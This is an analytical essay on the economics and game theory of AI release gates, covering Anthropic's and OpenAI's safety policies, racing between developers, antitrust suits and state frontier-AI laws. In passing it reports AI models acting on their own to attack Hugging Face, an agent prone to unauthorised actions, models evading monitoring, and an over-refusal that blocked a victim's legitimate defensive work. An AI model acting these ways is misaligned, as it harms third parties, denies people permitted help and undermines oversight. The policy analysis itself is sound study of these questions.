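If the model takes 20 weeks and the safeguards take 24, requiring the safeguards before release delays the launch by four weeks and costs the developer $400 million at the illustrative rate. Starting the safeguards four weeks earlier would avoid the whole loss. Starting them even earlier would gain nothing more, because the model would not be ready.

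Without a gate, the developer could launch in week 20 whether or not the safeguards were ready, so finishing them sooner would bring in no extra money. Because the gate makes the launch wait for the safeguards, each of those four weeks is worth $100 million, so even a sales manager with no interest in safety has a reason to want more engineers working on classifiers.

Safeguards determined when Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, as saying it was releasing Fable 5 at that point "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

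Safeguards can also delay a model before training begins. Anthropic delayed a model's pre-training by more than a month for security work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*. A delay at this stage pushes back every later step, and probably the launch too. Anthropic might have avoided it by starting the security work earlier.

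Work on safeguards for one model can also benefit later models. Anthropic was still using Fable 5's rerouting approach in Fable 5.2 five months later. If a developer can reuse most of its safeguards, *S* gets shorter with each model.

Some work, such as trying to jailbreak the final version of a model, can't start until that version exists. Each week of these tests delays the launch by a week, even when everything else is ready, so the developer always has a financial reason to shorten them. This may help explain why outside evaluators get so little time with new models.

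The argument also depends on managers expecting the company to enforce the gate. If they think the chief executive will waive it when the safeguards are late, they have little reason to fund an early start on them.

### When does an early release pay?

A developer may be tempted to launch before the safeguards are ready. In purely financial terms, this pays when

> *G* > Δ*p* × *C*,

where *G* is the profit gained by launching early, Δ*p* is the added chance of a serious incident, and *C* is what the incident would cost the developer.

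Suppose *G* is $400 million and Δ*p* is 1%. An early release then pays unless an incident would cost the developer more than $40 billion. If the incident would do $200 billion of damage in total, the expected damage is $2 billion, five times the developer's gain, so the release is a net loss for society. But if the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $200 million and it still profits. Waiting is in its financial interest only if it would pay for more than a fifth of the damage.

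Outside pressures change different parts of this calculation.

| Pressure | Effect on the calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for damage | Raises *C* | A company can't pay more than it has |
| Loss of customers' trust | Raises *C* | Customers may have no better supplier |
| Fines after an incident | Raise *C* | A cap may keep them far below the damage |
| Fines for releasing too early, even if nothing goes wrong | Lower *G* | A regulator has to notice the breach |
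| Harm that falls on other people | None, unless the developer has to pay for it | The developer can ignore it |

Insurance could make liability work better, because an insurer could charge more to cover a model with weak safeguards. The developer would then pay for the extra risk upfront, even if no incident followed. But Anthropic doubts that enough cover exists. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

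A developer's own market value may be a stronger restraint. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of that is an expected loss of $965 million, more than twice the $400 million gain in the example. However, this restraint works only if investors and customers would react strongly to an incident, and there's little sign of that so far. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company's revenue still grew by 47% that quarter. A much worse incident might have a different effect.

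An incident can also be expensive because it delays research. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks and then rebuild its research systems. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". At the illustrative rate, a two-week delay to the next launch would cost $200 million. The attack happened during testing, not after an early release, but a developer that launched early and caused a similar incident could lose much of the time it had gained.

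Δ*p*, the added risk, is the hardest term to estimate. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, the incident would have to cost the developer more than $400 billion for waiting to save money. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, so an executive who wants to launch can choose a low estimate in good faith. The risks also accumulate, so a developer that accepts an independent 1% risk at each of ten launches has nearly a 10% chance of at least one serious incident.

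### Costs that continue after the launch

Safeguards keep costing money after a model is released. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue. A flagged task run through the programming interface stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. This is worse for a business that runs agents overnight than for someone at a screen.

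False alarms can also send customers to a competitor. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's models, but they refused. Forlini reports that Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. Anthropic lost business it presumably wanted, and its caution did nothing for safety, since the customer was the victim of the attack.

Monitoring also adds to a developer's computing costs. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% for its research systems, though it says the cost varies substantially between kinds of work. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running models in its research would pay about $200 million more to monitor that work. The overhead for OpenAI's customer products could be higher or lower, because they use a different mix of checks.

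Fable's rule of keeping customers' data for 30 days seems to have put some of them off. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists Fable's data retention among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and notes that the company discusses the issue in its filing. He also blames unpopular Opus models and competition from Astra, so it's impossible to tell how much the retention rule mattered. But Anthropic later let eligible customers use Fable 5.2 without the rule, which suggests the company had heard enough complaints to act.

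A developer can often trade these running costs against delay. Suppose it can launch now with a crude filter that blocks too much, or wait *d* weeks for a precise one that is equally safe. If the crude filter would lose a fraction *f* of the model's extra profit, launching now is better when

> *f* < *d* / *L*.

With a four-week wait and a 12-week life, the crude filter is the better choice unless it loses more than a third of the profit. The developer can also improve the filter after launch. Penn told Axios that Anthropic expected Fable 5 to reroute fewer harmless requests over time.

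### What restraint can earn

A developer can still earn revenue from a model it holds back from the public. Once their free credits ran out, partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, two and a half times Fable 5's later price. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed 40% of Fable 5's usage to bring in the same revenue.

Anthropic almost certainly got much less than the illustrative $100 million a week. According to Rijo, about 250 of its customers each brought in more than $10 million over the year to September. If 50 organisations had each used Mythos Preview at a rate of $10 million a year, the total would have been about $10 million a week. The free credits, worth up to $100 million, would have covered ten weeks of that use, and Fable 5 came out after nine weeks.

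The high price may not have included much of a premium either. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security company Charlemagne Labs, suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer such a large model widely (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). If he was right, part of the price covered the cost of running the model.

Limited access is more valuable as a way to win large customers. Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Anthropic's approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who can block a large company from buying AI products. He said this three days after the announcement, so it was a prediction. TechCentral.ie notes that Anthropic has also faced accusations of exaggerating what Mythos could do.

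OpenAI has a similar interest. Forlini reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. Its trusted access programme therefore also introduces its salespeople to the organisations most likely to pay for advanced cyber abilities. Astra was first released to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). If those first customers bring in 20% of the extra profit, a four-week limited release costs $320 million at the illustrative rate instead of $400 million.

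Holding back a model might also win a developer goodwill from governments, though that goodwill is unreliable. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview for two months, but the US government still made it withdraw its two best models within days of Fable 5's release.

A developer can still use a model internally while holding back its release, and that use may be the most valuable thing it keeps. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model called Model 2 that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. The company had no plan to release it, but was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. For a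 company with that plan, losing a few weeks of sales matters less than losing the same amount of research time.

A safeguard requirement that applies only to public release costs a developer relatively little. OpenAI's Critical threshold, which also restricts development, costs much more because it can slow the research that produces the next model. A developer under financial pressure also has the most reason to weaken this kind of requirement.

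### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company files before its first sale of shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The filing is useful evidence because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors about its risks. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. The delay to pre-training is an example of such a slowdown, which makes the warning more informative than most of the standard text in these filings.

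Mills also quotes the filing's warning that the abilities of Anthropic's models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The company says its success depends largely on having the best models. It is therefore telling investors that it may have to delay releases until safeguards are ready, and that delays could hurt the business.

Anthropic's fixed costs add to that pressure. An amendment filed on 2 November puts its compute and infrastructure commitments at about $895 billion, which Rijo says it will pay over the next two decades. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year. Mills notes that customers can cut their usage relatively quickly, while many of Anthropic's payments will stay the same. Anthropic can still survive a month's delay, particularly since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, but several long delays in a row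 would be harder.

Anthropic's legal structure gives its managers some protection from impatient shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force a launch by voting. They can still sell their shares, which would lower the value of employees' stock and make it more expensive for the company to raise money.

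Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. That is the right test, but Anthropic has not yet faced it, because it held back Mythos Preview while its sales were growing fast. Nolan reported that its annualised revenue had risen 58% in March alone, before the hold began.

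Anthropic was already under some commercial pressure in September. Three sources said it was considering releasing a new model before its share sale to counter OpenAI's momentum after Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had recently called for an industry-wide slowdown. This shows that the date of a share sale can influence when a company wants a model to be ready, though wanting to answer a competitor is normal and doesn't show that Anthropic cut corners.

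### How customers and investors reacted

Anthropic's sales figures show no obvious damage from the Mythos hold. The company's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when it withheld its best model for nine weeks. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was on sale. Anthropic was already growing quickly and might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale, so the figures don't show that holding back a model raises sales. But if the hold had driven away many existing customers, the loss would probably have shown up in these figures.

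Investors don't seem to have been put off either. Nolan gave Anthropic's valuation as around $380 billion three days after it announced the hold, and Morningstar cites a later figure of $965 billion. Sales growth can explain most of that increase. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares when it announced its holds, so there was no share price to show how investors reacted on the day.

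This may change once shares in these companies trade daily. Morningstar's analyst advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models. If the share price falls whenever a launch slips, managers paid partly in shares will feel the cost immediately but won't see the benefit of an incident that never happened.

### Ways around a gate

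A release condition that costs money also gives the developer a reason to avoid triggering it, for example by testing less thoroughly. Suppose that a thorough test has a 30% chance of finding a dangerous ability, and that the developer must delay the launch by four weeks only if the test finds one. At the illustrative rate of $100 million a week, running the test has an expected cost of $120 million, so the developer may be tempted to run a less thorough one.

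The "cannot rule it out" standard that OpenAI applied to Astra reverses the incentive, because the developer has to wait unless the test clears the model. A test with a 70% chance of clearing it is worth $280 million. A developer that wants to launch quickly therefore has a reason to pay for good tests, but also a reason to accept weak evidence that the model is safe.

Developers can also set the threshold too high. They write their own thresholds, and each one they raise or leave out removes a possible delay. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even though its policy has no cyber threshold, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it left the threshold out to avoid delays. But a low threshold makes the developer spend money on safeguards for harmless models.

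If a policy treats "new models" differently from updates, a developer could avoid a review by calling a large improvement a minor version, or by dividing it among several releases that are each too small to need one. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by comparing each new model with those in the last Risk Report rather than with the last release, so several small improvements count together until the next report. But somebody at Anthropic still has to decide when a model is "significantly more capable" and needs a new analysis.

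A developer might also call a launch a "preview" or describe it as internal to postpone duties that begin with public deployment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview later than its policy required. The argument depends on when the model was publicly deployed. Anthropic's system card implies that this happened on 7 April, the day of the announcement, but the post disputes this with evidence about the launch partners. Even if the post is right, the company could have missed the deadline through carelessness or an honest reading of an unclear rule. There is no public evidence that either company has deliberately weakened a test or renamed a model to meet a release condition, but most such evidence would be inside the companies.

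## Can a developer hold a model back while its rivals release theirs?

A developer that delays a release alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and if the rival's model can do the same harm, the public may be no safer. Anthropic gave a version of this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause even if rivals did not. The argument is strong against stopping development for years, but the holds of 2026 suggest that it is much weaker against delaying a release for a few weeks.

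### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have a finished model whose safeguards aren't ready. Each must decide whether to hold back or release its model without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers below are what each outcome is worth to A and to B, in that order.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

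If B holds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by holding. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore release and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that releasing carries a penalty of 2. A lone releaser gets 2 instead of 4, and if both release, each gets 0. A now does better by holding whether B holds (3 against 2) or releases (1 against 0), and the same is true for B, so both hold. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, but it has to apply to both developers. If it applies only to A, perhaps because only A has made a public promise, then A holds, B releases, and A gets 1, the lowest payoff in the table.

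Without a penalty, the outcome can still change if a lone releaser gains less, for instance because customers distrust a company that rushed. Cut that gain from 4 to 2.5, and A prefers to hold if B holds (3 against 2.5) but to release if B releases (2 against 1). The outcome now depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold with probability *p*, holding is better when

> 3*p* + (1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3.

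Holding a model back is harder when a developer has more rivals. If developer A has four rivals that decide independently, and a release by any one of them would defeat the purpose of holding back, A has to be about 90% sure that each will hold back too.

Developers also face this choice again with every new model. Even with the original payoffs, A could hold until B releases, then release in every later round. If each future round counts δ times as much as the one before it, holding forever is worth 3/(1 − δ) to B, and releasing is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good for B when δ is 1/2 or more. But A has to be able to see what B is doing, which is easy with a public release and hard with training or internal use.

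### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

Before 2026, Anthropic publicly promised to hold back potentially catastrophic models until it had adequate protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed this promise, citing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

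This resembles the case in which only A bears the penalty, except that Anthropic claims a lone pause could make the world less safe, not just lower its own payoff.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite as an Anthropic employee, gave further reasons for it. He saw no quick way to protect Anthropic's model weights from state-backed thieves, so under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed the next threshold might have forced the company to stop for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments.

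He also thinks the evidence available at the time of a pause would convince few people. Anthropic could not show that the risk of weapons misuse from Claude Opus 4 was low, but after nine months of research it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped everything on such evidence would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

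Karnofsky doubts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, since he thinks some companies just behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. A company that would rather race than have everyone hold gets a payoff below 2 when both hold. More trust won't make it hold, though a large enough penalty might.

Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's new policy has no "pre-deployment gate mechanism" and that the company took back its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that the 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks may follow Anthropic and weaken theirs. Still, they came to view the rewrite more favourably, partly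 because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

The old promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund describe a footnote that at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act.

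But Anthropic didn't use this exception. It withdrew the whole commitment while saying that the situation it feared had not arisen, so the critics are right that it took back a promise it could still have kept. Karnofsky's account also suggests that the promise had some effect, since it would not have put pressure on the company's risk assessments if everyone had expected to ignore it. His better argument is that this pressure was making the assessments less reliable.

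On 2 April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", and said this had also been true of version 3.0. Five days later it announced that it was holding back Claude Mythos Preview. The clarification doesn't change A's options in the game, since A was always free to hold. The old commitment had made it embarrassing not to hold, and version 3.1 did not restore that pressure.

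### What the policies say about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets full requirements, which the company may relax if a competitor is careless. Anthropic, by contrast, starts with lighter requirements and adds stricter ones if it is well ahead or its competitors are careful.

| Situation | Anthropic's Appendix A | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | Full requirements |
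| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Must match or exceed them, and delay if necessary | Full requirements |
| A competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | Full requirements |
| A competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | No duty to delay | May relax its safeguards, but must keep them stronger than the competitor's |

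OpenAI can use its exception only if it has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did and judges that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and share information that supports its claim to be more careful than the competitor. These conditions are decent, but the least careful developer still determines how far OpenAI's safeguards can fall. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without relying on the exception, saying the safeguards were sufficient.

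Anthropic must disclose more if it believes the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and justifies going ahead partly because competitors pose the same risk anyway. It must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also needs approval from its board and trust.

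Mowshowitz points out that Appendix A leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead. The two clauses that can force a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) widened that threshold to cover a doubling in the rate of AI progress that the company observes or expects. The omission became more important in November 2026, when Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

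The clauses may therefore soon apply to a real model, if they don't already. But neither seems likely to require a delay, because Anthropic probably lacks the necessary evidence. It would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will have one can show that the risk is contained.

### Does holding back alone achieve anything?

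Suppose a developer holds back a model for *h* months, and attackers could get the same abilities elsewhere after *g* months. The hold keeps those abilities from attackers for *h* or *g* months, whichever is shorter, so it gives some protection against misuse unless attackers can already get them elsewhere (*g* = 0).

If closed rivals have good safeguards, *g* is roughly how far open-weight models lag behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated that lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The hold on Mythos Preview lasted nine weeks and the one on Astra about four, so both ended long before open-weight models were likely to catch up. If Anthropic had instead held Mythos Preview for a year, the last five or six months would have done little to stop attackers. A closed competitor with poor safeguards could shorten *g* further.

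Holding a model back may also slow rivals that are behind, because they can't train on its answers if only a few vetted organisations can use it.

A few weeks also give defenders such as Mozilla time to fix flaws in their software, and those fixes work whichever model the attackers use. Volunteer projects benefit less because they take longer to fix flaws.

The collective action argument is also strongest for misuse. A criminal needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, so a careful developer can do little about the risk once a rival has released such a model. The argument is weaker for unauthorised actions by the models themselves, because each model prone to them causes additional accidents. Even if a rival had released an agent as prone to such actions as OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would still have prevented accidents by not releasing Astra.

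Anthropic also argued that a developer that pauses loses its ability to do safety research. That is plausible for a long pause in development, but it hardly applies to a short hold on release, when staff can keep using the model for research.

It is unclear whether rivals copied the holds of 2026. OpenAI and Google both now offer vetted defenders abilities that they block for other customers, much as Anthropic did in April. But OpenAI had already rated a model High for cybersecurity in February and might have restricted these abilities anyway. OpenAI slowed Astra because of its own policy, after its own models had attacked another company.

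Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for one way good practice can spread. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take much more interest in it. This could reduce what a developer gains by releasing alone, if careless companies found it harder to hire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, and so encourages others to join both races. He thinks even the best current practice is far from adequate, which would mean that spreading it isn't worth encouraging the race to build more powerful AI.

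There is some evidence that rivals kept releasing models while others were held back, but less that they exploited the delays. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 eight days before OpenAI had a replacement for the cancelled Astra upgrade, but Anthropic may have planned that date regardless of the cancellation.

Holding a model back also did not clearly leave a developer with the lowest payoff. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it withheld Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose when it announced new delays on 30 November. Investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement, in which Anthropic also asked Congress to slow its rivals.

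Those new delays test the argument better than the short holds did. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to better protect the weights and work on alignment. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would be giving up almost half of it. It may give up more, since Amodei says he could extend the delay, as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

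### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Good tools could help companies see what their rivals are doing, so they would know if one broke an agreement and could respond.

Amodei made a broader proposal in September. He wanted companies to accept embedded evaluators, and he wanted democratic governments to work with industry to govern the pace of AI. He also wanted the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the proposal.

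Public support of this kind requires little sacrifice and does not change the payoffs. It may make each company think the others are more likely to hold back their models, which helps if the payoff for releasing alone is only 2.5 but not if it is 4. Embedded evaluators could do more if they are allowed to tell outsiders when a company breaks its commitment.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

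A fixed wait matters most when research is fast. If each model takes a year of work, adding two or three months makes a modest difference. But if AI cut that work to a week, a wait of 60 to 90 days would still limit a developer to about four to six generations a year. Developers could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, unless somebody independent decides what counts as "much stronger".

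Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait of its own. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it will wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones. That would still allow as many as 26 generations a year. As the game would lead one to expect, Anthropic accepts two weeks alone but proposes two or three months for everyone, although Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment that may grow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing a separate policy on the pace of research.

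### Regulatory capture and antitrust

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that companies were trying to shape regulation to suit themselves. Others had made similar complaints. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that an earlier call by Anthropic for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed for its share sale.

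Parts of the plan fit the complaint. Audits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators would cost a small company more in proportion to its revenue, so they could protect the leaders from new competitors. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, but a law might not spare them. The proposed wait fits the complaint less well. It would stop the leader from using its best model for research while everyone behind it caught up, so a company that cared only about its lead would be foolish to ask for it.

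Two developers that agree to hold back their models may also break the law, even though joint restraint is the better outcome for both in the game. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not cover a developer that holds back alone, because that developer has made no agreement.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the four had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris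 Lehane, confirmed that the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

The plaintiffs don't have to show that the safety concerns are fake, and Stan notes that they don't allege this. In the game, each developer gains 1 when both hold instead of both releasing. Some of that gain might come from avoiding accidents, and some, at customers' expense, from no longer having to compete. A good motive may not be enough in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety. An agreement on how to test a model is probably easier to defend than one on when to release it.

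Lawyers and officials disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of contributors. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse".

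The government has been unsympathetic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The two requests are compatible, because companies that expect legislation to take years might want permission to cooperate until then. But a broad exemption would also let them agree on things that have little to do with safety.

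Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the consumers who sued do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for rules. If a law required every developer to wait, the companies would not need an agreement with one another, and any of them could be penalized for releasing early.

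## Can governments make release gates binding?

A law that made every developer wait would remove the worry that careful companies lose customers to careless ones. Governments have tried three approaches so far. California and New York require developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. The European Union requires them to keep a model's risk acceptable. In June 2026, the US government forced one developer to withdraw its best models and pressed another to limit a release. It did not publish the conditions a model has to meet.

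### Promises that a state can enforce

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

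The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, which can be in a system card, by the time it launches a model. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

A large developer breaks the law if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework;
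- fails to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not forbid the release of any model, however dangerous. A developer violates the law if it launches a model without the working safeguards that its framework requires before release, but a developer that has committed only to considering the risks can launch after doing so.

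When the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself partly by calling its own framework ambiguous. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the law has no such excuse for failing to comply with a framework. Ambiguity would therefore help OpenAI more against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of noncompliance.

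SB 53 also covers less cyber risk than OpenAI's thresholds do. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs each of the model's steps doesn't seem to fit any of these, though an attack the model carries out on its own after a criminal gives it a goal might fit the second.

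*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that leaving out such attacks was a mistake.

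Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Legislators then weakened SB 53 before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

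New York also dropped a ban on dangerous releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that bring the act close to SB 53 and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation.

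New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the state's financial regulator can write further rules. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it doesn't test whether a model is safe. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

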